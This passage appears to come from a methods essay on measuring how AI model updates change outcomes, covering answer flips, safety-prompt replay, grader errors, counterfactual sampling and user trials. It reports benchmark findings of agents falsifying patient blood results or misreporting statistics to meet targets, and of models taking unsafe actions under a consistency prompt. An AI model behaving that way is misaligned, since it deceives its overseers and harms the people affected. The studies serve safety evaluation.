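Many of the changes are too large for noise to explain. Half of the Qwen questions that he counted as changed moved by at least 90 percentage points, and half of the Llama ones by at least 50. If nothing had changed, even a question near 50% would move by 50 points only about 4% of the time. So updates seem to move many questions in each direction, but the shares of 21% and 28% probably include some questions that didn't change.

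Cacioli also checked his counts by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. Qwen got worse on 254 questions, fewer than the shuffled results' 95th percentile of 299. But this check may tell us little. Tossing a coin to decide whether each of Qwen's 560 changed questions had improved or worsened would also give a 95th percentile of about 299, so the shuffling apparently swapped each question's ten old answers with its ten new ones as a block. Such a swap can reverse a change but never remove it, so the test can show whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether either number exceeds noise.

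Another problem with the Llama counts is that the 321 improved and 270 worsened questions Cacioli gives for the shuffling test make up 30% of the 2,000 rather than 21%. The mixed-group method would be a better check. We could put five old and five new runs of each question in one group and the rest in another, then count how many questions still seemed to change.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared his results with single *greedy* runs, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word. Evaluators often rely on these because they seem to remove the randomness. The greedy runs showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that the index had classed as changed, or 42%. A question can go from being right nine times in ten to six times in ten without its likeliest answer changing. Some of the 179 may be the index's mistakes rather than the greedy runs'. In the other direction, 83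 of the 329 flips in the greedy runs, or 25%, were on questions that the index classed as unchanged. (The abstract describes this as 25% of the unchanged questions, but it is 25% of the flips.)

### Predicting negative flips

A developer who can't prevent every negative flip might try to predict which prompts will produce one and let the old model answer those. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using multiple-choice questions, maths problems and programming tasks. They tried several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer or a large difference between the probabilities the two models gave to the same text, but no single sign worked best in every case.

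We can test whether low confidence identifies flipped answers by pairing an answer that went from right to wrong with one that stayed right. Among the multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right, the new model was less confident in the flipped answer 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In normal use, though, nobody knows which questions the old model got right. Across all 3,000 questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

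In three cases, Sheng and Lu then compared the two models to pick the riskiest 10% of prompts and sent those back to the old model. In one case, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips among 164 programming problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two, it repaired between a quarter and a third of the flips but lost about as many of the new model's correct answers. The clear gain in the first case is weak evidence, because Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results. The same trade-off would apply to a safeguard, because sending prompts back to the old model would also bring back some of the harm that the new one prevents.

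Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent the flips during training instead. They trained a small add-on for the new model, pushing its predictions towards the new model's wherever the add-on chose the right next word and towards the old model's wherever it didn't. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example when updating Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also argue that developers should avoid needless changes even where both models are wrong, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes.

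### Replaying safety prompts

These results all concern right and wrong answers, mostly from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Harmful outputs from larger models might be more or less stable. Some recent safety studies have run the same prompts many times, and others have compared successive model versions, but none of the main examples does both.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. An AI grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of these changes happened because Larsen varied the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The label changed on 5% to 12% of requests with the temperature fixed at zero, and on 13% to 24% with it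 fixed at 1.0.

The number of runs a developer needs therefore depends on the request and on the temperature that users get. For Llama 3.1, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the answers to all 15 requests about self-harm were almost always the same. Larsen's four models included Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but he compared only their overall refusal rates, which were 81.3% for Qwen 2.5 and 92.5% for Qwen 3. We can't tell from these rates whether Qwen 3 helped with any requests that Qwen 2.5 had refused.

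Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, compared old and new models from nine families. They tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, on 40 scenarios in which honest work falls short of a target. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30, and it could reach the target by falsifying other patients' blood results. The researchers ran every model on two wordings of each scenario.

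Misconduct rose from 40% of runs with xAI's Grok 4.1 to 63% with Grok 4.20, and from 6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 21% with GPT-5.5. Only these changes in the misconduct rate were clearly larger than sampling noise. Both are average effects. Li and colleagues ran each version of a scenario once per model, at temperature zero, so the results can't reliably show which scenarios got worse. They also warn against using the rates to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

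For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 prompts written by professional testers to four models and later to their successors, and people rated how harmful the answers were. They report that the newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did so slightly less often. The sizes of the changes are uncertain because each model answered each prompt only once and some of the paper's figures conflict. Its summary gives a 4% fall in the rate of harmful answers to text-only prompts between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but its separate figures for the two models show a rise from 4% to 26%.

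A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the prompts that Larsen and Ford used. A replay should therefore include harmless requests and count needless refusals as failures. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, after training on human preferences, became reluctant to answer "What are the toughest questions in the world?", which it had previously answered well. The replay should report needless refusals separately, since otherwise a fall in dangerous answers could hide a rise in unhelpful ones. For the provider in the safeguard example, refusing to talk to a user in distress might be worse than giving a dangerous answer.

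### When the grader is wrong

Repeated runs average out the model's randomness, but not a grader's consistent errors. If a grader mistakes a polite warning at the start of a dangerous answer for a refusal, it will probably do so in all 20 runs. An error that affects both versions equally may cancel out in the comparison. But if only the new model has learned to begin with a warning, the grader's scores will show a false improvement.

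The choice of grader can change the results a lot. Larsen had two AI models grade the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89% of the answers, but one labelled 1,955 as full help with a harmful request and the other labelled 2,915. Zhu and colleagues used three graders to count negative flips after one round of preference training, and got negative flip rates of 56%, 40% and 24% for the same pair of models.

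Simple rules can be even less reliable. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful overstated the success of attacks by 2 to 3 times on the model the attacks were designed for, and by 6 to 16 times on other generations of Google's Gemma models. Many answers that aren't refusals are still of no use to someone who wants to do harm.

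A grader can also label identical answers differently. When Larsen ran Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, it gave five word-for-word identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the grader gave mixed labels in nine of those cases. A developer can easily fix this by grading identical answers once and reusing the label. Wrong answer keys are harder to deal with. If the key is wrong, a change from the key's answer to the right one counts as a negative flip. Zhong and colleagues found more wrong or debatable keys than usual among the questions on which large models seemed to have got worse, though many of the keys were correct.

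People should therefore check a random sample of the apparent flips in both directions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Ford and colleagues' raters did not know which model they were rating. Li and colleagues used a panel of four AI graders, and in 96.5% of runs at least three of them agreed on whether there had been misconduct. But no human checked the verdicts, so the graders could have made the same mistake.

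### Conversations that would have gone differently

Replay works best for a single reply, because in a longer conversation the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer. Suppose the old model asked a user in distress what had happened, and she wrote back about her divorce. If the new model gives her a crisis line's number instead, her saved message no longer fits the conversation. She might have thanked the new model, argued with it or closed the app.

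The developer could replay one reply at a time, giving both models the saved conversation up to that point. This shows how both models would respond to the same history, but the new model might never have led to that history. The developer could also have an AI model play the user, so that the conversation can develop differently with each version. The result then depends on how well the simulated user imitates a real one. For example, a simulated user that reacts well to every referral would miss the users who feel rejected.

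Agents are easier to replay when they deal only with software. Li and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that they could set up identically each time. The files changed according to what the agent did, so the researchers could start each version from the same point and let their actions diverge. When an agent emails a customer or negotiates with a supplier, the developer again has to guess how people would have replied.

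Even for a single reply, the developer has to hold everything else the model reads fixed, including the *system prompt*, the instructions that the provider adds before the user's first message. *History Anchors* (2026) covers 100 scenarios in which the saved history contains three consecutive harmful steps and the model has to choose the next step. With a plain system prompt, GPT-5.5 and three other leading models never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added one sentence asking the models to stay consistent with their earlier behaviour, they chose one 91% to 98% of the time. If a provider edits its system prompt between two releases and replays only the new model with the new prompt, it could easily mistake the effect of the edit for an effect of retraining.

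### Choosing which prompts to replay

Developers often build their test sets from prompts that went wrong with the old model. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 20% chance of getting a harmful output, and the developer saves the 200 that got one on the first try. If the developer runs those 200 again on the same model, only about 40 will get a harmful output. A new model identical to the old one would therefore seem to have fixed about 160 prompts. A similar effect probably contributed to Cacioli's results. Among the questions that Llama 3 got right at most two times in ten, he counted 163 as improved and none as worsened. He attributes part of this pattern to scores near the bottom having little or no room to fall.

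The developer can avoid the illusion by running the old model again alongside the new one rather than relying on its original failures. But the set would still contain few prompts that the old model handled safely, and those are the only ones on which the new model could cause harm that the old one didn't. Attack prompts found by testing the old model have the same weakness. In the Gemma tests, attacks that got harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A new model can therefore look much safer on the old attacks, even though attackers would look for new ones. For a fair comparison, testers should put the same effort into attacking each model.

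Small differences between prompts can matter too. Li and colleagues tested two scenarios in which an agent checked experimental results against a statistical threshold and wrote a report. Misconduct occurred in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A test set with only the grant scenario would have made the models look far more honest.

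The mix of prompts also affects the totals. Suppose a test set has 1,000 everyday prompts and 1,000 attacks, and an update fixes the responses to 300 attacks but spoils the responses to 20 everyday prompts. In the test set, fixed responses outnumber spoiled ones by 15 to 1. But if only one real prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the update fixes 300 responses and spoils about 20,000 per million user prompts. To estimate the update's effect on real use, the developer needs a random sample of real prompts, or at least has to weight each kind of prompt by how often users send it.

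## How the model's own randomness affects per-case labels

Suppose a developer has run one prompt many thousands of times and knows that the old model gives a harmful reply 30% of the time and the new model 20%. A user sends that prompt to the new model, gets a harmful reply, and asks whether the old model would have given her a safe one. If the developer runs the old model again, some replies will be harmful and others safe, and the developer can't tell which one she would have got. Answering her question requires a rule, which statisticians call a *coupling*, for pairing the random draws of the two models.

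### Three pairings of the same two models

The simplest rule is to let each model draw independently. The new model is then harmful and the old one safe in 14% of pairs (0.2 × 0.7), and the reverse happens in 24% (0.3 × 0.8). We could also pair harmful runs with harmful runs as often as possible, or as rarely as possible.

| Pairing | Harm caused | Harm prevented | Harmed either way | Unharmed either way |
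|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Most agreement | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Most opposed | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

Under all three rules, the old model is harmful 30% of the time and the new one 20%. But the chance that the old model would not have harmed this user is 70% under the first rule, zero under the second and 100% under the third. More runs wouldn't show which rule is right, because each run involves only one model.

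This resembles the problem with Tables A and B, where two different splits fitted the same trial. But there we assumed that each user had two fixed outcomes, one of them hidden. Here the developer can inspect both models completely and still find no answer, because neither model's probabilities specify how to match its draws to the other's.

The choice of pairing matters less for prompts with more predictable results. If an update raises a prompt's probability of harm from 5% to 95%, the "harm caused" share is between 90% and 95% under any pairing. Many of the answers that changed in Cacioli's Qwen comparison had probability shifts of about that size.

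### How a sampler picks a word

A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called a sampler picks one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats the sampler as a fixed function that determines the token from the probabilities and some random *noise*. We can therefore define giving another model "the same luck" as running the function with the same noise and that model's probabilities.

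*Gumbel-max* sampling is one such function:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each token's probability.
2. For each token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate its noise, −log(−log u).
3. Add the noise to the logarithm.
4. Pick the token with the highest total.

With noise from this distribution, the model picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. Suppose a reply to a user in distress begins "You could", and the next token can be "talk", "rest" or "call".

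| Token | Old probability | New probability | Noise | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.37 | −0.69 + 0.37 = −0.32 | −0.92 + 0.37 = −0.55 |
| rest | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.19 | −1.20 − 0.19 = −1.39 | −2.30 − 0.19 = −2.49 |
| call | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −1.61 + 0.67 = −0.94 | −0.69 + 0.67 = −0.02 |

With this noise, the old model writes "talk" and the new one writes "call". Over many draws, the two models would pick the same token about 65% of the time, compared with 33% if they drew independently.

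Another sampler lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a random number lands. If the order is "talk", "rest", "call", the number 0.45 lands on "talk" for the old model and "rest" for the new one. If the order is "talk", "call", "rest", it still lands on "talk" for the old model but lands on "call" for the new one. The order is arbitrary and doesn't affect how often either model writes any word, but it changes what the new model "would have" written. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give a similar example with four outcomes and point out that no data could show which order is right.

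### Sharing the draws to reduce noise

For estimating an average effect, this ambiguity is harmless, and a developer can even exploit it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, run the models under comparison on the same noise. Each model's own replies are as varied as before, and the expected difference between the models' scores is the same. Only the variance of that difference changes:

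variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws. For the prompt with harm rates of 30% and 20%, the variance of the difference per pair of runs is 0.37 if the draws are independent, 0.09 if the two outcomes agree as often as possible, and 0.49 if they disagree as often as possible. To estimate the 10-point difference with a standard error of two points, the developer would need 925, 225 or 1,225 pairs, respectively.

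Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama family. When they compared a one-billion-parameter model with a three-billion-parameter one on computer science exam questions, sharing draws reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models, but very different models showed almost no correlation and so no reduction. The exam questions are a slightly artificial test, because each answer was a single letter and an evaluator could have read its probability directly instead of sampling. But the researchers report similar results on maths and programming tasks, which require longer answers.

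Sharing draws can change the result when evaluators count wins. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees one reply from each model and picks the better one or declares a tie. If the judge always prefers a safe reply to a harmful one, the new model wins 24% of comparisons on our prompt when replies are paired independently, but 10% when they are paired to agree as often as possible. Subtracting the percentage the old model wins gives 10 percentage points in both cases. A *win rate* doesn't subtract the old model's wins, so it depends on how the replies are paired, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also notes.

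With three or more models, the ranking can change too. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each of which has one good answer and one bad one:

| Model | Chance of good answer, prompt 1 | Chance of good answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.15675 | 0.0225 |
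| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.16225 | 0.0300 |

Model 1 ranks last when the models' random draws are independent and first when they are shared, and even unlimited data would not change either ranking. In an experiment with 500 real user questions and GPT-4o as the judge, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were independent, but ranked first alone when they were shared.

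Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that randomness may confound the usual rankings. In their three-model example, the shared-draw ranking matches the order of the models' average chances of a good answer. But the shared-draw and usual win rates are each correct for the way they pair the models' draws. An evaluator who wants to rank models by average quality can compare the averages directly.

### Rewriting a reply that already exists

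Chatzi and colleagues use shared noise to study how changing a word in a particular output would change the text after it. Their program stores the state of the random number generator at every step, so it can regenerate that text with the original noise. In one test, Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure and loses everything she loves. When the researchers changed her name to Maeve and drew fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence and a half stayed the same, but then the plot changed and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 altered outputs from two models, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original than drawing fresh noise did.

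A provider that receives a complaint has usually not stored the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* how to draw noise that could have produced an existing text. At each step, their method draws a total of log probability and noise for the token the model wrote, then draws a lower total for every other token. Subtracting each token's log probability from its total leaves the noise, which the method then uses to sample from the changed model.

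Many different noise values could have produced the same old reply. If the old model wrote "talk" in the earlier example, about 70% of the possible noise would also make the new model write "talk", and the other 30% would make it write "call". So even after we choose Gumbel-max, an old reply generally gives us only a probability for the label.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of small changes to a model. They edited GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated ordinary Wikipedia-style sentences unrelated to the museum. The new sentences differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, measured by the changes needed to turn one into the other. With an unchanged model, the method would have reproduced every sentence exactly, so the edit caused the differences. Of the regenerated sentences about the Louvre, 45% still put it in Paris.

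*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to produce alternative versions of students' writing, and lets the user adjust how strongly the noise pulls the new text towards the original. This adjustment is sensible when the aim is to produce similar text, but it would also change our estimate of what the other model would have written, and we have no way to find the correct setting for that estimate.

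### Counterfactual stability

The main argument for Gumbel-max is a property that Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose the old model wrote token i. With the same noise, the new model may write token j instead only if

new probability of j / old probability of j > new probability of i / old probability of i

In the three-token example, the probability of "rest" fell to a third of its old value, while the probability of "talk" fell less, to four-fifths. Noise that gave "talk" under the old model therefore cannot give "rest" under the new one. The first version of the line sampler broke this rule, and its result seems perverse.

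Sharing noise also works better than independent draws when the two models are identical. If each has a 30% chance of harm on a prompt, independent draws label 21% of pairs "harm caused" and another 21% "harm prevented", while shared noise gives no pairs either label. The line sampler produces the same result as long as the order of the tokens stays the same, so this advantage supports sharing noise but doesn't favor Gumbel-max over the line sampler.

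Stability is much harder to defend as a way of counting harms. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which means the change can move cases in only one direction. If we treat a whole reply as either harmful or safe, that gives the "most agreement" row of the first table. An update that lowers a prompt's harm rate could then never cause a harmful reply to that prompt, so a developer's report of "no harm caused" on this basis would follow from the assumption rather than from data.

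With three or more outcomes, stability does not determine a single answer. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that the pairing with the most agreement between tokens satisfies stability as well as Gumbel-max does. Under that pairing, an old "talk" would have become "call" 20% of the time instead of 30%. They also describe a treatment that leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, cuts the chance of a better one from 30% to 20% and raises the chance of the best one from 50% to 60%. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, stability still allows a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment to have the bad one with it. Haugh and Singal conclude that anyone who assumes stability has to justify it with knowledge of the subject.

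The result also depends on whether we apply stability to tokens or to whole replies. Suppose both models open with "Sure" 30% of the time, "Well" 20% and "First" 50%. The old model's reply is harmful whenever it opens with "Sure", and the new model's whenever it opens with "Well". If we apply stability to tokens, shared noise makes both models choose the same opening every time, so their replies are never both harmful. The update then causes harm in 20% of pairs and prevents it in 30%, which is the "most opposed" row. If we apply stability to whole replies, we get the opposite extreme, where the update causes harm in no pairs and prevents it in 10%.

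Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max differently. They assume that each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from one common distribution, and that the option with the highest total is chosen. This follows a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Under these assumptions, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities when there are more than two options. They acknowledge that they adopt Thurstone's model mainly because of precedent.

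A better defence of Gumbel-max might be that real software uses it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that it is how the default sampler works in PyTorch, a popular programming library. A provider that had logged its random numbers could therefore find out what the same program would have produced with the old model loaded. But the finding would apply only to that sampler and those random numbers. Another sampler with the same output probabilities for every user could give a different answer, and a user who had really been on the old version would probably have got different random numbers anyway.

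Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose choosing the mechanism by a measurable criterion, such as how little an estimate varies. This seems right for average effects, since every valid pairing has the same average and the developer can pick the least noisy one. But the number of harms caused and the verdict on one user's reply themselves depend on the pairing. A developer who publishes such a figure should name the pairing and give the range that other pairings allow. For our prompt, that range is 0 to 0.20 for harms caused and 0.10 to 0.30 for harms prevented. Similar arithmetic gives bounds for people, whose outcomes nobody can rerun.

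### Where shared draws stop matching

Sharing noise token by token requires the two models to have the same vocabulary. If "crisis" is one token in one model and two tokens in the other, the noise for the single token has no counterpart in the second model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to work with single characters, but existing methods for doing this rely on approximations that might change how the models compare.

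The developer also needs the model's next-token probabilities or control of the sampler. A company can get either for its own models, but outsiders who see only the finished text cannot. Many services restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens. Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max then no longer guarantees stability, although it still kept the texts more similar in their tests.

Long replies are a bigger obstacle. If two models pick the same token 99% of the time at each step, about 37% of their 100-token replies will be identical, but only about 4 in 100,000 of their 1,000-token replies. After the first difference, each model continues a different text. One extra word also shifts everything after it, so the random number that determined the name of a helpline in one reply may determine a comma in the other. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same failure in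 computer simulations, where an early change can cause later events to receive each other's random numbers. Its remedy is to tie each random number to a particular event, but two diverging conversations have no obvious list of shared events.

Shared draws can still be worth trying on long replies. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found, in an economic simulation, that sharing draws helps when the paired outcomes are positively correlated and makes no difference when they are unrelated. A developer can check the correlation by running a few hundred pairs first. If the models tend to be harmful on different draws, as in the "Sure" and "Well" example, independent draws will give a more precise estimate.

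## Measuring harm rates among people with and without the change

The provider can't replay a user's 90 days by matching random draws, so it has to estimate p1 from one group of users who get the early referral and p0 from another group who don't.

### Randomising individual users

Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the two groups comparable. The provider's software could randomly assign each user a version when they first mention being in distress. In the trial imagined earlier, 150 of the 5,000 users without the change and 100 of the 5,000 with it were harmed, so the estimated harm rates are 3% and 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, which accounts for chance differences between the groups, is 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

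The denominator of each rate is everyone the provider assigned to that half, including users who closed the app without reading the referral. Statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Dropping those users would bias the comparison, because they may be in more danger than the rest and nobody can identify the comparable users in the other half to drop them too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, kept every participant in the analysis, however little they used the app.

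The provider still has to assume that users with the change don't affect users without it, and that the provider finds harms equally well in both halves. To meet the second condition, it would have to contact users afterwards or get their permission to check medical records, because hospital stays don't appear in chat logs.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% *power*. Each arm of the trial (each of the groups it compares) then needs about

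n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For harm rates of 3% and 2%, this is 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 3,800.

| Harm rate without the change | Harm rate with the change | People per arm | Harms expected in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 3,800 | 114 and 76 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 390,000 | 117 and 78 |

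Both trials need to observe about the same number of harms, so the one where harms are a hundred times rarer needs about a hundred times as many people.

The largest AI companies have enough users for the second trial, but they would have to find the 195 people who came to harm among 780,000 participants. The trial can be much smaller if the provider can recognise people at high risk in advance and study only them. Suppose one user in 100 mentions being in distress and the others are in no danger. A harm rate of 3 in 10,000 among all users is then equivalent to a rate of 3% among those in distress, and a trial of only that group needs a hundredth as many people.

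A small trial in which nobody is harmed is weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 people are harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

### Randomising groups, start dates or reminders

If users pass the crisis line's number to one another, or a school has to adopt a tool as a whole, researchers can randomise groups instead of individuals. They then have to assume only that the groups don't affect each other. But people in the same school tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra pupil adds less information than a person from elsewhere would. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per group and ρ measures how alike members of the same group are. With 50 people per group and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, and the trial for 3% against 2% needs about 7,500 people,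 or 150 groups, in each arm. Researchers would learn very little from randomising just two large schools, because they couldn't distinguish the tool's effect from any other difference between the schools.

Sometimes a provider has already decided to give everyone the change and can only choose when. In a *staggered rollout*, it randomizes the order in which regions get the change, then compares regions that have it with regions still waiting during the same weeks. This avoids mistaking a seasonal rise in distress for an effect of the change. The comparison assumes that people who are waiting don't behave differently because they know the change is coming. The 90-day window also limits how quickly the rollout can proceed. If the second region switched after 30 days, nobody there could complete a 90-day period without the change. Companies often release updates in stages, but if paying subscribers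 get an update first, comparing them with free users mixes the update's effect with other differences between the groups.

Other changes, such as the parental controls announced in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), only work if people choose to use them. A provider can't make parents use such controls, but it can send a reminder to a random half of them. Researchers call this design *randomised encouragement*. Suppose the reminder raises the share of families using the controls from 10% to 30%, and the harm rate among their children is 2.8% with the reminder and 3.0% without it. If the reminder affected harm only by getting those extra 20% of families to use the controls, the controls must have lowered the harm rate among children in those families by 0.2 percentage points divided by 0.2, or one percentage point.

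The calculation assumes that the reminder doesn't discourage anyone from using the controls and affects children only by getting families to use them. The second assumption would fail if the reminder also prompted parents to have a talk with their child. The result applies only to families who used the controls because of the reminder, and they may differ from those who would have used them anyway and those who ignored the reminder. Detecting the difference between 3.0% and 2.8% would take about 110,000 families per arm, because the effect is diluted by the other 80% of families, whose use of the controls the reminder doesn't change.

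### Trying both versions on the same person

In a *crossover trial*, each participant uses both versions, in random order. Suppose a nurse writes 800 medication summaries, using an AI tool for 400 chosen at random. She makes an error in 20 of the summaries written with the tool (5%) and 40 of the others (10%). The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 8.6, which is good evidence that the tool reduces this nurse's error rate. Trials that randomise each person to only one version cannot show this for any individual, even if they are larger.

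As with Holland's light switch, the nurse's response has to stay the same throughout, and using the tool on one summary must not affect her work on the next. If she learns from the tool's corrections, her unaided work will improve and the trial's estimate of the benefit will be too low. The estimate will be too high if she gets out of practice. Researchers often leave a gap between conditions to let such effects fade, but a gap doesn't make people forget what they have learned.

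Even a perfect crossover trial measures only the tool's average effect on one writer over many summaries. She wrote each summary once, either with the tool or without it, so we still don't know whether the tool caused a particular error.

The method doesn't work for deaths and hospital stays. A user who dies while using one version can't try the other, and a week in hospital may change how someone responds to a chatbot for years afterward. One person also can't repeat the comparison enough times. If someone's risk in each 90-day period is 3% without the change and 2% with it, the sample-size formula gives about 3,800 periods under each version, which is more than 900 years of each.

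### What trials of chatbots and laboratory novices found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those using text.

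That comparison is less reliable than you would expect from random assignment, because Fang and colleagues adjusted it for how long people used ChatGPT each day, which the voices affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The adjustment in effect compares people with equal usage, but five minutes a day was above average for text and below average for the engaging voice, so the people being compared may have differed to begin with.

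The trial's best-known result is that heavier users were lonelier and socialised less. This is only a correlation, because the trial didn't randomise the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

The groups in two other trials could be used to answer that question. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) blocked AI assistants in the browsers of some people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and found that the block reduced loneliness. The two trials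 have different baselines, and taking a chatbot away from a regular user may not have an equal and opposite effect to giving one to a newcomer.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and companion-like. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions raised participants' sadness at the end of their conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the cold ones. But the average effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks, though warmth could still have helped some people and hurt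 others.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individual participants by how their feelings had changed over the month. They found that 23% had become sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They calculate a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who get a warm version rather than a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. This is an average effect of about four percentage points, so it shows only the net change. The figure would be the same if warmth caused the pattern in three of every 23 people and prevented it in two others.

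The pattern also can't identify which people warmth affected, because a participant who changed that way with a warm version might have done so with a cold one. Judging from the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report, about a fifth of the people with cold versions changed that way.

### A trial of dangerous skills

Some trials measure whether AI could help people harm others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques for making a virus, using a harmless one. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with some safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%).

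This doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula for sample size, raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 400 people per arm. After seeing the results, they devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may also help more.

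We don't know whether any of the four people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. AI may also have stopped someone else from succeeding. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, the only task that fewer people finished with AI than without.

Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's effect on people's success at growing cells, the task with the most successes, varied with reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* likewise found no clear differences in effect by demographics or initial mental health. Such results are weak evidence that everyone responds alike. Estimating the difference in effect between two equal halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as estimating the overall effect with the same precision. People with the same recorded traits can also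 respond differently.

### Sudden product changes as natural experiments

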